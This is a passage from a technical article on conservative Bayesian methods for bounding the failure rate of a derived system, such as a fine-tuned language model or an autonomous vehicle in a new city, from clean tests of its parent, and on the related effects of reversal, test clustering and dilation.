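They then worked out how high the new system's failure rate could be, given $c$ and some knowledge of the old system. Their method started with a simpler problem about one system.

### One system and one belief

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a form of robust Bayesian analysis in which the assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate and reports the worst answer consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach with a problem from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor's shutdown software was supposed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage the argument seems to have been that reasonable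 confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is valid.

Suppose an assessor will say only that the failure rate is below some bound $p$ with confidence $1-a$. (Here $p$ is a fixed bound instead of the parent's actual rate, and $a$ is the doubt about that bound instead of a discount factor.) The quantity of interest is the expected failure rate, which is also the probability that the next task fails. To make it as large as the belief allows, move all the probability below $p$ up to $p$ itself, and all the probability above $p$ up to 1. The expected failure rate is then

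$$(1-a)\,p+a$$

This worst-case figure can never be smaller than the doubt $a$. To justify a figure of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues conceded that a result this severe was unlikely to be useful in practice.

Clean tests help immediately, because a system that fails on every task cannot pass even one. The worst prior still has only two points. The probability $1-a$ stays at $p$, but the probability $a$ moves from 1 down to some rate $z$. The worst $z$ is low enough to survive the tests but far enough above $p$ to do harm. After $n$ clean tests, the expected failure rate $S$ is

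$$S=\frac{(1-a)\,p\,(1-p)^n+a\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-a)(1-p)^n+a\,(1-z)^n},\qquad z=\frac{1+nS}{n+1}$$

The second equation picks out the worst $z$, and a computer can solve the two together. Bishop and colleagues give these results for a bound of 0.05%:

| Clean tests | Worst case with 90% confidence in the bound | Worst case with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
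| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

A hundred tests remove most of the increase in the worst-case failure rate that comes from specifying so little about the original belief. But the worst-case rate stops falling at 0.05%, the bound stated in that belief.

### Two systems on a unit square

This calculation applies to a system that stays the same. Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that their results for a single system hold only between significant updates, such as further training of a classifier, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for the change. The 2020 paper provides such a model.

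Each possible pair of failure rates is a point in a unit square, with the parent's rate on the horizontal axis and the derivative's on the vertical axis. A prior is a probability distribution over this square. The derivative is no worse than the parent at points on or below the diagonal, and the parent fails to meet the bound at points to the right of the vertical line at $p$. The assessor's beliefs fix the total probability on or below the diagonal at $c$ and the total probability to the right of the vertical line at $a$.

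These lines cut the square into four regions, and only one of them limits the derivative's failure rate to $p$ or less. It is the region where the parent meets the bound and the derivative is no worse than the parent. In the other three, the derivative could fail on every task. Even the corner where both models always fail counts as "no worse". If the first region has probability $M$, the worst expected failure rate is therefore

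$$pM+1\cdot(1-M)=1-M(1-p)$$

It remains to find the smallest possible $M$. The "no worse" pairs have a total probability of $c$, and at most $a$ of that can belong to parents that miss the bound. At least $c-a$ is left for the first region, so the worst expected failure rate is

$$1-(c-a)(1-p)\quad\text{if } c>a,\qquad\text{and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In this worst case, a derivative is worse than its parent only when the parent is good. The derivative of a bad parent is no worse than its parent, but it can still be bad. The two stated beliefs allow this case.

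Once the derivative has passed some tests, the worst prior again gives its failure rate only two possible values, $p$ and $z$. The earlier formula for $S$ still works if we replace the doubt $a$ with $1-c+a$. The two doubts add up, so someone who is 90% sure that the derivative is no worse and 99% sure of the parent's bound gets the same answer as someone who knows nothing about the parent but is 89% sure that the derivative meets the bound.

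Littlewood and colleagues give examples for a bound of 0.1% and a doubt of 0.01. The table lists them, along with the 2.1% figure, which was calculated from the formula.

| No-worse confidence | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.513% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 0.99 | 2.1% | 0.171% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.135% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

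Knowing the parent's failure rate exactly would barely lower the worst-case failure rate for an untested derivative. If the parent fails exactly 0.1% of the time and we are 90% confident that the derivative is no worse, the worst case is still 10.1%, because the remaining 10% of the probability can fall on derivatives that always fail.

### The running example

The parent with 3,000 clean tests has a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.1% is also nearly 5%, so we can take $p=0.001$ and $a=0.05$. For the illustration that follows, suppose our confidence that the derivative is no worse than the parent is 0.9.

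Before any test of the derivative, the worst expected failure rate is $1-0.85\times0.999$, or 15.1%. It falls to 0.68% after 10 clean tests, 0.16% after 100, and 0.106% after 1,000.

The figure for 100 tests comes from a prior with 85% of its probability at a failure rate of 0.1% and 15% at 1.15%. A model that fails on 1.15% of tasks has a 31% chance of passing all 100 tests, compared with 90% for a model that fails on 0.1%. After 100 passes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 1.15% rate from 15% to 5.8%, so the expected failure rate is $0.942\times0.1\%+0.058\times1.15\%$. Under this prior, the passes also raise the confidence that the derivative is no worse than its parent from 90% to 96%.

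For comparison, the derivative's own 100 tests, with a uniform prior and no evidence from the parent, gave an expected failure rate of 0.98%. The belief about the parent therefore reduces the estimate about sixfold. Even a much weaker belief would help, since with only 0.5 confidence that the derivative is no worse than the parent, the worst-case rate starts at 55% and falls to 0.42% after 100 clean tests.

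A high failure rate can still have a non-negligible probability when the expected rate is 0.16%. If the buyer asks for the probability that the derivative fails on more than 1% of tasks, the worst prior instead places the 15% probability just above a 1% failure rate, and the upper probability after 100 clean tests is 6.7%. With ten per cent contamination, the upper probability was 4.0%.

### Why the bound stops at p

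No number of failure-free tests on the derivative can bring the worst case in this example below 0.1%. The assessor said that the parent's rate was probably no more than 0.1%, and that the derivative's was probably no more than the parent's. Both statements hold if both rates are exactly 0.1%. A model with that rate can pass any finite number of tests, and the stated beliefs do not commit any probability to a lower rate that the tests could favour. After about 1,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who ignored the parent and started from a uniform prior would get a lower figure.

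An assessor can lower the worst case by also stating $\theta$, the probability that the parent never fails. If the parent never fails and the derivative is no worse, the derivative never fails either. Both conditions hold with probability at least $c+\theta-1$, so if $\theta$ is greater than $1-c$, every prior in the set puts some probability on a perfect derivative. Each clean test then raises that probability relative to the probability of any nonzero failure rate, and the worst case falls towards zero. With $c=0.9$, a 0.1% bound and a doubt of 0.01, Littlewood and colleagues find that $\theta=0.5$ lowers the worst case after 1,000 clean tests from 0.104% to 0.036%. After 10,000 clean tests it is 0.0037%.

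Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, also combine a belief in faultlessness with operating experience from before a change. They find that the earlier experience can add a lot of confidence, especially while there is little experience from after the change.

### Could a language model have a failure rate of zero?

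For some software the belief is reasonable. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who thinks that a system with a very simple job, a simple design and some formal verification may be completely correct. They also describe someone who knows that a system is too complex to be correct but is fairly confident that it will fail extremely rarely. The two opinions need different evidence, and Bishop and colleagues thought that real experts would be more comfortable with the first.

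A language model fits the second description much better. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most of the established methods for gaining assurance, most obviously formal proof of correctness. A model that samples its answers also usually gives every possible response some probability, however small, including the wrong ones, so its failure rate can be exactly zero only if something else blocks all the failures. Testing cannot show that the rate is zero, since a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests.

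A very low failure rate would work nearly as well as zero, because the worst case would then be no higher than that low rate. Bishop and colleagues considered this option but doubted that experts could estimate such small probabilities. For a tested parent, though, the test record can help with the estimate. Under a uniform prior, 3,000 clean tests give a full distribution for the parent's failure rate, which yields both the 0.1% bound and a 10% chance that the rate is below 0.0035%.

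Littlewood and colleagues also solve this version of the problem. With a no-worse confidence of 0.9, the derivative can have up to a 10% probability of being worse than its parent, and in the worst case that probability falls on the best 10% of parents. The derivative's lowest possible failure rate is then the rate that separates the best 10% of parents from the rest. In the running example, the worst case therefore stops at 0.0035% instead of 0.1%, and the assessor doesn't have to believe that a language model could be perfect. But the assessor does have to defend the uniform prior for the parent, which the single bound was meant to avoid.

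### The danger of reusing the parent's distribution

Suppose we have a whole distribution for the parent's failure rate, and the assessor is certain that the derivative is no worse, so that $c=1$. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to take the parent's distribution as the derivative's prior and then update it with the derivative's tests. This procedure seems cautious because the derivative can only be better than the prior suggests.

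In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that the parent fails on 0.01% of tasks and a 10% chance that it fails on half of them. If we use these probabilities as the prior for the derivative, its expected failure rate is about 5% before testing and about 0.01% after it passes 100 tests, because a model that fails half the time would almost certainly have failed at least one.

Now suppose the new version fails on 1% of tasks instead of 50% in the bad case, and is unchanged in the good case. This derivative is certainly no worse than its parent, and its expected failure rate before testing is 0.11%. But a model that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so a clean record does not rule out the bad case. The expected failure rate after a clean record is 0.049%, about five times the figure from the reused prior.

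The partial repair improved the derivative but also made its remaining faults harder to detect. The general proof uses the same effect. In the worst case, the derivative has the same failure rate as the parent whenever the parent's rate is below some value $z$, and has the rate $z$ whenever the parent's is higher. This moves probability away from rates that testing would quickly expose and towards $z$, a rate at which the derivative can still pass the tests. Before any testing, this effect is absent, and the reused prior does give the correct worst case.

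In one of their examples, the parent's distribution has a mean failure rate of 0.1% and $c$ is 1. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case failure rate is 0.0138%, while the reused prior gives 0.0083%. After 100,000 clean tests, the figures are 0.0026% and 0.0009%.

The next table shows both approaches applied to the running example. The first two result columns assume 0.9 confidence that the derivative is no worse than the parent, and the last uses the parent's distribution as the derivative's prior.

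| Clean derivative tests | Worst case from the parent's 0.1% bound | Worst case from the parent's whole distribution | Reused prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1% | 10.0% | 0.033% |
| 10 | 0.68% | 0.41% | 0.033% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0.075% | 0.032% |
| 1,000 | 0.106% | 0.033% | 0.025% |
| Limit | 0.1% | 0.0035% | 0 |

Most of the optimism in the last column comes from ignoring the 10% chance that the derivative is worse. If $c$ were 1, the reused prior's figure would be almost exactly right after 100 clean tests, but the true worst case would be about 5% higher after 3,000 and 64% higher after 30,000. The error is small at first because the parent's record has already made high failure rates very unlikely. For a derivative with few tests of its own, doubt about $c$ matters far more than the subtler error that Littlewood and colleagues discovered.

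### Where a no-worse confidence could come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had stated $c$ as a number, but they suggest several ways to choose one. Programmers who fix a bug succeed more often than they make things worse, so 0.5 would be a cautious value for a bug fix. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system could justify a much higher value, though not certainty, because the check might introduce a design fault.

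Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, analyse a new system that consists of the old one plus a monitor that can only prevent unsafe actions. The old system would also have failed on every task where the new one fails unsafely, so the new failure rate cannot be higher, whatever the old rate was. An output filter on an unchanged language model is a close parallel if "failure" means producing a harmful answer, but the argument no longer holds if refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, because the filter can then cause new failures.

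No such argument applies to fine-tuning, because it changes the model's responses throughout and the developer usually aims to improve one kind of task. The bug-fix figure of 0.5 can't be assumed to apply either, because it relies on experience with people who were trying to reduce failures. Measured failure rates for earlier parent models and their derivatives would be a better basis for choosing a figure.

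The worst case also depends on whether the confidence applies equally to good and bad parents. The 2020 calculation assumes only an overall figure, so its worst case puts all the deteriorations among the good parents. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement, in which the new system has the same probability of being no worse whatever the old system's failure rate. In the running example, this lowers the worst case before testing only from 15.1% to 14.6%. But combined with the parent's whole distribution, it removes the limit of 0.0035%, because even the best parents now have a 90% chance of a derivative that is no worse. Which belief is justified depends on why $c$ is high. An added monitor supports the stronger belief, but a general record of successful updates may support only the weaker one.

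Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies to an unchanged system that moves to new work, if $c$ is the probability that the new environment is no more demanding than the old. As a warning, they cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where an inertial platform from Ariane 4 was reused in the mistaken belief that the new conditions were no harder. If a language model moves from summarizing to coding, the belief that coding is no more demanding would need its own evidence.

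In all these results, the parent's tests matter only through the beliefs they support. Salako, Strigini and Zhao later included both systems' test counts directly in the calculation, in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*.

### Future tasks and recorded failures

A buyer may care less about the next task than about getting through the next thousand without a failure. Bishop and colleagues warned against calculating that chance as $(1-S)^{1000}$, where $S$ is the worst expected failure rate, because the worst prior for a thousand tasks differs from the worst prior for one. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad derived the lowest possible chance of surviving a given number of future tasks when an assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. In the running example, the assessor gives 85% probability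 to failure rates at or below 0.1% and 15% to higher rates. After 100 clean derivative tests, the lowest chance of surviving 1,000 more tasks is 33%. The formula $(1-S)^{1000}$ gives 20%, which is safe here but needlessly pessimistic.

They also allow for failures in the test record. If the derivative fails once in its 100 tests, the worst case becomes certain failure. The assessor said only that the rate was probably below 0.1%, so all of that probability could lie at exactly zero. A single failure rules out a rate of zero, which leaves only the probability above 0.1%, and that could lie arbitrarily close to 1. Salako and Muhammad show that with failures on record the assessor needs at least three intervals to get a useful answer. In practice this means also stating how likely it is that the rate is low but not practically zero.

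One of their comparisons shows how much more testing is needed when the prior is only partly specified. The goal is a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 tasks. A uniform prior requires 4,602 tests if there are no failures and 9,229 if there is one. They then keep only three facts about the uniform prior: the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with these facts requires 46,861 tests without a failure, or 52,320 with one. When there are no failures, about nine tenths of these tests are needed only because the rest of the uniform prior's shape is not assumed.

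These figures still rely on tests being independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly. The evidence must also be complete. In their study of vehicle software, they found that even a conservative method could give optimistic answers when the log counted failures without recording their type. *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the mathematics to several unknown quantities at once and to beliefs about overlapping ranges. An assessor can therefore add more detailed beliefs about parent and derivative without a new proof each time.

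Developers usually respond to a failure by patching the model, and may then want to restart the count of failure-free tests. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more conservative to keep counting the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the patch changed nothing.

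## How clean tests of the parent change the tests the derivative needs

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) includes the parent's test count directly, which lets us ask how many tests a derivative must pass when its parent has already passed a given number. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so a derivative would start from zero. Salako and colleagues consider this too harsh, because a small change usually makes the old evidence less relevant but not worthless.

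### Two test counts and four kinds of belief

Call the old system A and the new one B. If A fails at rate $x$ and B at rate $y$, the probability of $n_A$ clean tests of A and $n_B$ clean tests of B is

$$L(x,y)=(1-x)^{n_A}(1-y)^{n_B}$$

The quantity of interest is the probability, after these tests, that B's failure rate is no higher than a target $t$. Salako and colleagues find the lowest value of this probability that the assessor's prior beliefs allow. Those beliefs can be of four kinds:

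- Neither system's failure rate is below some tiny floor $f$. A car, for instance, can always have a catastrophic tyre failure.
- With probability $\theta$, a system's failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $g$, which is stricter than the target. The assessor may believe this about A alone or about both systems.
- With probability $c$, B is no worse than A. A more detailed version gives the probability that B is no worse than A and A's failure rate is also below a chosen value.
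- B has the same probability $c$ of being no worse than A in each of three ranges of A's failure rate: low, middle and high.

Suppose the assessor holds the goal belief about both systems, and $c$ is greater than $\theta$. The worst prior then puts probability $c+\theta-1$ on both systems just meeting the goal, $1-c$ on an A at the floor with a B that just misses the target, and $c-\theta$ on both systems just missing the target. The remaining $1-c$ belongs to pairs in which A always fails, and a single clean test of A eliminates those. The lowest confidence in B is therefore

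$$\frac{(c+\theta-1)\,L(g,g)}{(c+\theta-1)\,L(g,g)+(1-c)\,L(f,t)+(c-\theta)\,L(t,t)}$$

### An autonomous vehicle in a second city

In the main example, a company has driven an autonomous vehicle in city A without a fatal accident and wants to use it in city B. Each mile counts as one test. The target is $10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per mile, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. The goal is $10^{-10}$ and the floor is $10^{-15}$. The company is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal in each city, and it needs 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the target in city B.

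Without evidence from city A, the odds that the vehicle meets the target start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about $1+9.9\times10^{-9}$, so the company needs $\ln(19/9)/(9.9\times10^{-9})$, or 75.5 million clean miles.

Suppose the vehicle has driven 75.5 million clean miles in city A, and the company is 95% confident that city B is no more dangerous. Before any driving in city B, the three terms in the formula are $0.85\times0.992=0.844$, $0.05\times1=0.050$ and $0.05\times0.470=0.024$. The confidence is $0.844/(0.844+0.050+0.024)$, or 92%. Reaching 95% takes 50.9 million clean miles in city B, a third fewer than before.

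The next table gives the clean miles needed in city B, in millions, calculated from the formulas of Salako and colleagues.

| Clean miles in city A | $c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 | $c=0.95$ | $c=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 76.6 |
| 75.5 million | 88.1 | 50.9 | 11.9 |
| 460 million | 92.0 | 16.9 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 97.5 | 21.3 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 188 | 112 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 1,097 | 1,021 | 854 |

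Every figure in the top row is above 75.5 million, so one clean mile in city A slightly weakens the case for city B. With $c=0.95$, that mile lowers the confidence from 90% to 89.5%. The worst prior puts 5% of its probability on a vehicle that always crashes in city A but is very safe in city B. The first clean mile rules out that vehicle, which removes some of the support for city B.

Raising the no-worse confidence $c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes nothing, and at these values clean miles in city A never help. The company is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal in city B, so at most 10% of the probability can fall on cases where it misses the target there. In the worst case, the vehicle performs excellently in city A in all of those cases. Any further doubt that the vehicle is no worse in city B can only fall on cases where it meets the goal in both cities and is very slightly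 worse in city B, so that doubt doesn't affect the result. Clean miles can help only when $c$ exceeds 0.9, because some of the bad cases in city B must then also be bad in city A, where clean miles can rule them out.

### Why a longer clean record can hurt

With $c=0.95$, the number of clean miles needed in city B is lowest after about 460 million clean miles in city A. Beyond that, it rises without limit, in the long run by one mile for every 99 additional clean miles in city A.

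The cause is the pair in which A is at the floor and B just misses the target. A vehicle with one fatal accident per $10^{15}$ miles will almost certainly complete any realistic number of clean miles. A vehicle that just meets the goal has a 37% chance of completing 10 billion clean miles and less than a 0.01% chance of completing 100 billion. A longer clean record therefore makes a nearly perfect A more probable relative to a merely good one, and the worst prior pairs that nearly perfect A with an inadequate B.

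Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this pairing because experience would not normally support it, but none of the four kinds of belief rules it out. They suggest that an absurd worst case may mean the assessor has left out a justified belief or made a mistake. The worst case may also be the limit of a sequence of plausible priors, and then the assessor cannot dismiss it just because the conclusion is unwelcome.

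The missing belief is unconditional improvement, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues added a year later and which keeps $c$ the same at every failure rate of A. Three broad ranges are not enough, because within the lowest range the very best values of A can still go with a bad B. Under unconditional improvement, clean tests of A cannot change the probability that B is no worse. If $c$ is greater than $\theta$, the lowest confidence in B approaches

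$$\frac{c\,(1-g)^{n_B}}{c\,(1-g)^{n_B}+(1-c)(1-t)^{n_B}}$$

as A's clean record grows. With no tests of B, this is simply $c$. The company with $c=0.95$ could in theory get almost all the way to its required 95% without driving in city B at all. In a doctoral thesis, Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, reports that this belief gives less pessimistic results in a broad set of practical situations.

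The reversal concerns one particular result, a long clean record. Dilation is a different condition, in which the range widens whatever the observation shows.

### The reversal in the running example

A car company would need hundreds of millions of clean miles to see the reversal, but 3,000 tests of a language model can be enough. Suppose that before any testing, an assessor was 90% confident that the parent's failure rate was at most 0.1%, and 90% confident that the derivative would be no worse. The assessor had no separate opinion about the derivative. The buyer's target is a failure rate of at most 1%.

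Under the worst prior, the probability is 0.8 that both models fail on 0.1% of tasks, 0.1 that the parent never fails while the derivative fails on just over 1%, and 0.1 that both fail on just over 1%.

| Clean parent tests | Lowest confidence in the derivative after 100 clean tests | Clean derivative tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 173 |
| 219 | 93.5% | 132 |
| 3,000 | 49.6% | 428 |

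For the same records, the earlier calculation, based on the parent's 0.1% bound, gave an upper probability of 6.7% of missing the target, or 93.3% confidence of meeting it. The results differ because the assessor in that calculation held the no-worse confidence at 0.9 after seeing the parent's clean record. Here the assessor states it beforehand, and in the worst case the parent's 3,000 clean tests lower it from 90% to 28%. Keeping it at 0.9 after seeing a long clean record is a stronger claim, because it implies that the parent's excellent record is no reason to expect the derivative to be worse than the parent. If the assessor adds unconditional improvement, the lowest confidence after 100 clean derivative tests approaches 95.7% as the parent's tests accumulate.

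Unconditional improvement is doubtful for fine-tuning. A derivative has less room to improve on a parent that almost never fails than on a poor one, and more room to get worse, so it is probably less likely to be "no worse" than the reliable parent. A weaker belief would still limit the loss of confidence. If the derivative has at least an 80% chance of meeting the buyer's target however good its parent is, a clean parent record can't lower the confidence below 80%. Developers could test this belief by measuring how often derivatives of very reliable parents met similar targets.

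### What a fine-tuner can show

Salako and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence for a no-worse claim. The table sets each beside its nearest equivalent for a language model.

| Evidence that B is no worse than A | Nearest equivalent for a language model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| B comes from a development process that usually gives more reliable systems | A fine-tuning recipe with a good track record | It describes the recipe in general, not this derivative |
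| B is A with known defects removed | Fine-tuning to correct observed failures | Training can cause new failures |
| B is A with an independent safety check added | An output filter on an unchanged parent | It does not cover retraining the model behind the filter |
| A is a test environment with more of the demands that known hardware limits make difficult | Tests with more of the tasks known to be difficult for this model | The assessor must know which tasks those are |
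| A is a test environment with more of the demands that caused trouble for similar software | Tests with more of the tasks on which similar models failed | The claim holds only for expected failure rates |
| B is the same product in an environment that seems less demanding | The same model given apparently easier work | It says nothing about a change to the weights |

A track record is the evidence a fine-tuner is most likely to have. But it is a comparison between typical products of two processes. A parent with an unusually good record may be an exception, so the reversal is still possible.

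Removing defects gives a stronger argument if nothing else changes, but fine-tuning usually changes other things too. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to call software tools. In its breakdown of errors, unparseable calls fell from 80.7% to 0.76%, while calls to tools that did not exist rose from 0.04% to 24.7% and calls to the wrong function rose from 3.3% to 23.6%. Some of these errors may have been hidden before, since a model that can't write a valid call can't choose the wrong tool. Whether the derivative is "no worse" depends on the definition of failure, because an unparseable call usually does nothing, while a valid call to the wrong function may delete a file.

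A safety check can similarly become less effective when the model behind it changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a neural network as its driver and a separate monitor that could brake in an emergency. In heavy traffic, a later version of the driver had 26% fewer crashes than an earlier one when each drove alone, but 18% more when each had the same monitor. The monitor prevented 75% of the earlier driver's crashes but only 60% of the later driver's, because the crashes that further training eliminated were mostly ones the monitor could prevent. The simulated car was far less safe than a real one, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Likewise, a filter's success rate with a parent language model may not apply to its derivative.

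The argument from harder tests is more useful. In the earlier illustration, a parent never failed at summarizing and failed on 0.5% of coding tasks. If coding made up half of the tests but only a tenth of use, the parent would fail 0.25% of the time in tests and 0.05% in use, so the tests would overstate the failure rate in use. The argument requires the failure rate on each type of task to be the same in testing and in use. Fine-tuning can change those rates, so difficult tests of the parent prove little about the derivative. However, a developer can test the derivative itself on a harder mix of tasks than it will get in use.

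### When the tests are not independent

All these results assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relaxed the assumption with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It adds one quantity, $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the failure rate is $x$, the probability of $n$ clean tests is

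$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and the probability of a clean record reduces to $(1-x)^n$. When $\lambda=1$, every test repeats the result of the first, so the probability is $1-x$ however many tests there are. A system that fails 1% of the time would then have a 99% chance of passing them all.

They considered assessors who gave a 5% probability to this kind of clustering and another 5% to failures and successes that alternate more than chance would predict. As clean tests accumulated, the lowest confidence in the target rose to a maximum and then fell towards zero. The possibility of alternation had no noticeable effect. The mechanism resembles that of the reversal because the worst prior again contains an unfavourable explanation that a longer clean record does not make less likely.

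This example uses the parent alone, with the same 90% prior confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1% and a 5% probability that its test results cluster. The lowest confidence that the rate is at most 1% is then 93% after 220 clean tests but only 47% after 3,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the lowest confidence would be 82% if the probability of clustering were 1%, and practically 100% if the tests were independent.

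A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that confidence can avoid falling towards zero if the assessor believes the software may have no faults, or if the tests produce a few failures. With a 70% probability of no faults and a 5% probability of clustering, confidence rises towards about 93%. This is little help with a language model, which can hardly be faultless. Failures help because an isolated failure among many successes shows that the results are not all copies of the first. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. This does not work if the assessor's initial doubt about independence is too strong.

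Careful test design can remove some causes of clustering. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern across questions when a model's answers were drawn independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Testers can easily vary the seed and examples from test to test, but it is harder to rule out a grader that misses failures or a test generator that never produces the difficult prompts. Salako and Zhao list both as possible reasons for a misleading clean record.

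The formula for two systems also assumes that, given their failure rates, A's results provide no further information about B's. That assumption is unlikely to hold if parent and derivative answer the same prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture are especially likely to make the same errors. If the parent passed because the test set happened to miss its weak spots, the derivative may pass for the same reason. Testing the derivative on new prompts from the operational profile avoids this problem.

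The operational profile must also stay fixed within each test count. It can differ between A and B, as it did for the two cities, but then the no-worse confidence has to cover the change in profile as well as the change in model. Within a single count, the Klotz model cannot represent software updates or failures that become more common at certain times. If a developer updates the parent halfway through its 3,000 tests, the two halves are tests of different systems, and combining them requires a separate no-worse belief.

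## Dilation, where new evidence widens the range

Some tests widen a range of probabilities whatever their result. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of this effect, which they called *dilation*. Let $D$ be the event that a derivative is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate is above the buyer's limit. Write $\underline P$ for the lower probability and $\overline P$ for the upper. A test dilates $D$ if

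$$\underline P(D\mid R)<\underline P(D)\le\overline P(D)<\overline P(D\mid R)\quad\text{for every possible result } R$$

Dilation requires every possible result to widen the range, so there is no dilation if a failure would widen it but a pass would not. The reversal in the previous section arises only when the parent's record is clean, so it is a different effect.

### A parent test with an unknown link

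Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a derivative is unsafe at exactly 20%. Someone offers another test of the parent, which the parent has an even chance of passing. The assessor has no idea how the result bears on the derivative's safety.

Let $j$ be the probability that the parent passes and the derivative is unsafe. $j$ can be anything from 0 to 0.2, since the derivative's overall probability of being unsafe is 0.2. The probability that the derivative is unsafe is $j/0.5$ after a pass and $(0.2-j)/0.5$ after a failure.

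| Link between the test and the derivative | $j$ | Chance unsafe after a pass | Chance unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass is the best possible sign | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| No link | 0.1 | 20% | 20% |
| A pass is the worst possible sign | 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

After either a pass or a failure, the chance lies between 0 and 40%. The assessor started with a single number and now has a wide range, and could have predicted the widening before anyone ran the test.

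A pass could be a bad sign. For example, a developer who sees the parent pass a hard test might fine-tune it more boldly. If the assessor can rule out such cases, so that a pass never makes danger more likely, $j$ is at most 0.1. The range is then 0 to 20% after a pass and 20% to 40% after a failure, and the dilation is gone. Both ranges are still wider than the original single number, but the two results now lead to different conclusions, and a pass can no longer raise the worst-case probability of danger.

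### When dilation can occur

The assumption about direction is that no prior in the set makes danger more likely after a pass. If it holds, a pass cannot raise the upper probability of danger, whatever the set of priors.

Ordinary tests of the derivative itself automatically satisfy this assumption. A pass is less likely at any failure rate above the buyer's limit than at any rate below it, so a pass counts against $D$ under every prior. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) prove a general version of this in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. Direct tests can still dilate other events. For example, suppose the possible failure rates are divided into ten equal bands, each with a probability of 10%, and any distribution is allowed within each band. One test then widens the probability of the 40–50% band from exactly 10% to a range of 7.4% to 10.9% if the model fails, or 9.3%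 to 13.0% if it passes. Buyers would rarely ask about such a band, though, because they usually want to know whether the failure rate is too high.

The main theorem for tests of the parent, from Wasserman and Seidenfeld, applies to a credal set that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. A test with two outcomes can dilate $D$ only if the result and $D$ are independent under at least one prior in the set. In the proof, the prior that gives $D$ the lowest probability after a result must make $D$ less likely after that result than before, because its new value is below the whole original range. Similarly, the prior that gives $D$ the highest probability after the same result must make $D$ more likely. Mixing the two priors in gradually changing proportions must therefore produce, at some point, a prior under which the result doesn't change the probability of $D$.

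If every prior treats the result and $D$ as independent, the range cannot change. Dilation therefore occurs only if the assessor can neither rule out independence nor be sure of it.

Dilation also requires the possible dependence to be strong compared with the initial uncertainty. Suppose that under one prior, the derivative has a 15% chance of being unsafe, and a pass lowers that chance. Under another, the chance is 25%, and a pass raises it. The credal set contains these two priors and their mixtures, and the test still has an even chance of a pass. If a result moves both estimates by the same number of points, the condition in the 1994 paper requires that movement to exceed the initial 10-point gap between them.

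| Movement | First prior, after pass / failure | Second prior, after pass / failure | Range after a pass | Range after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
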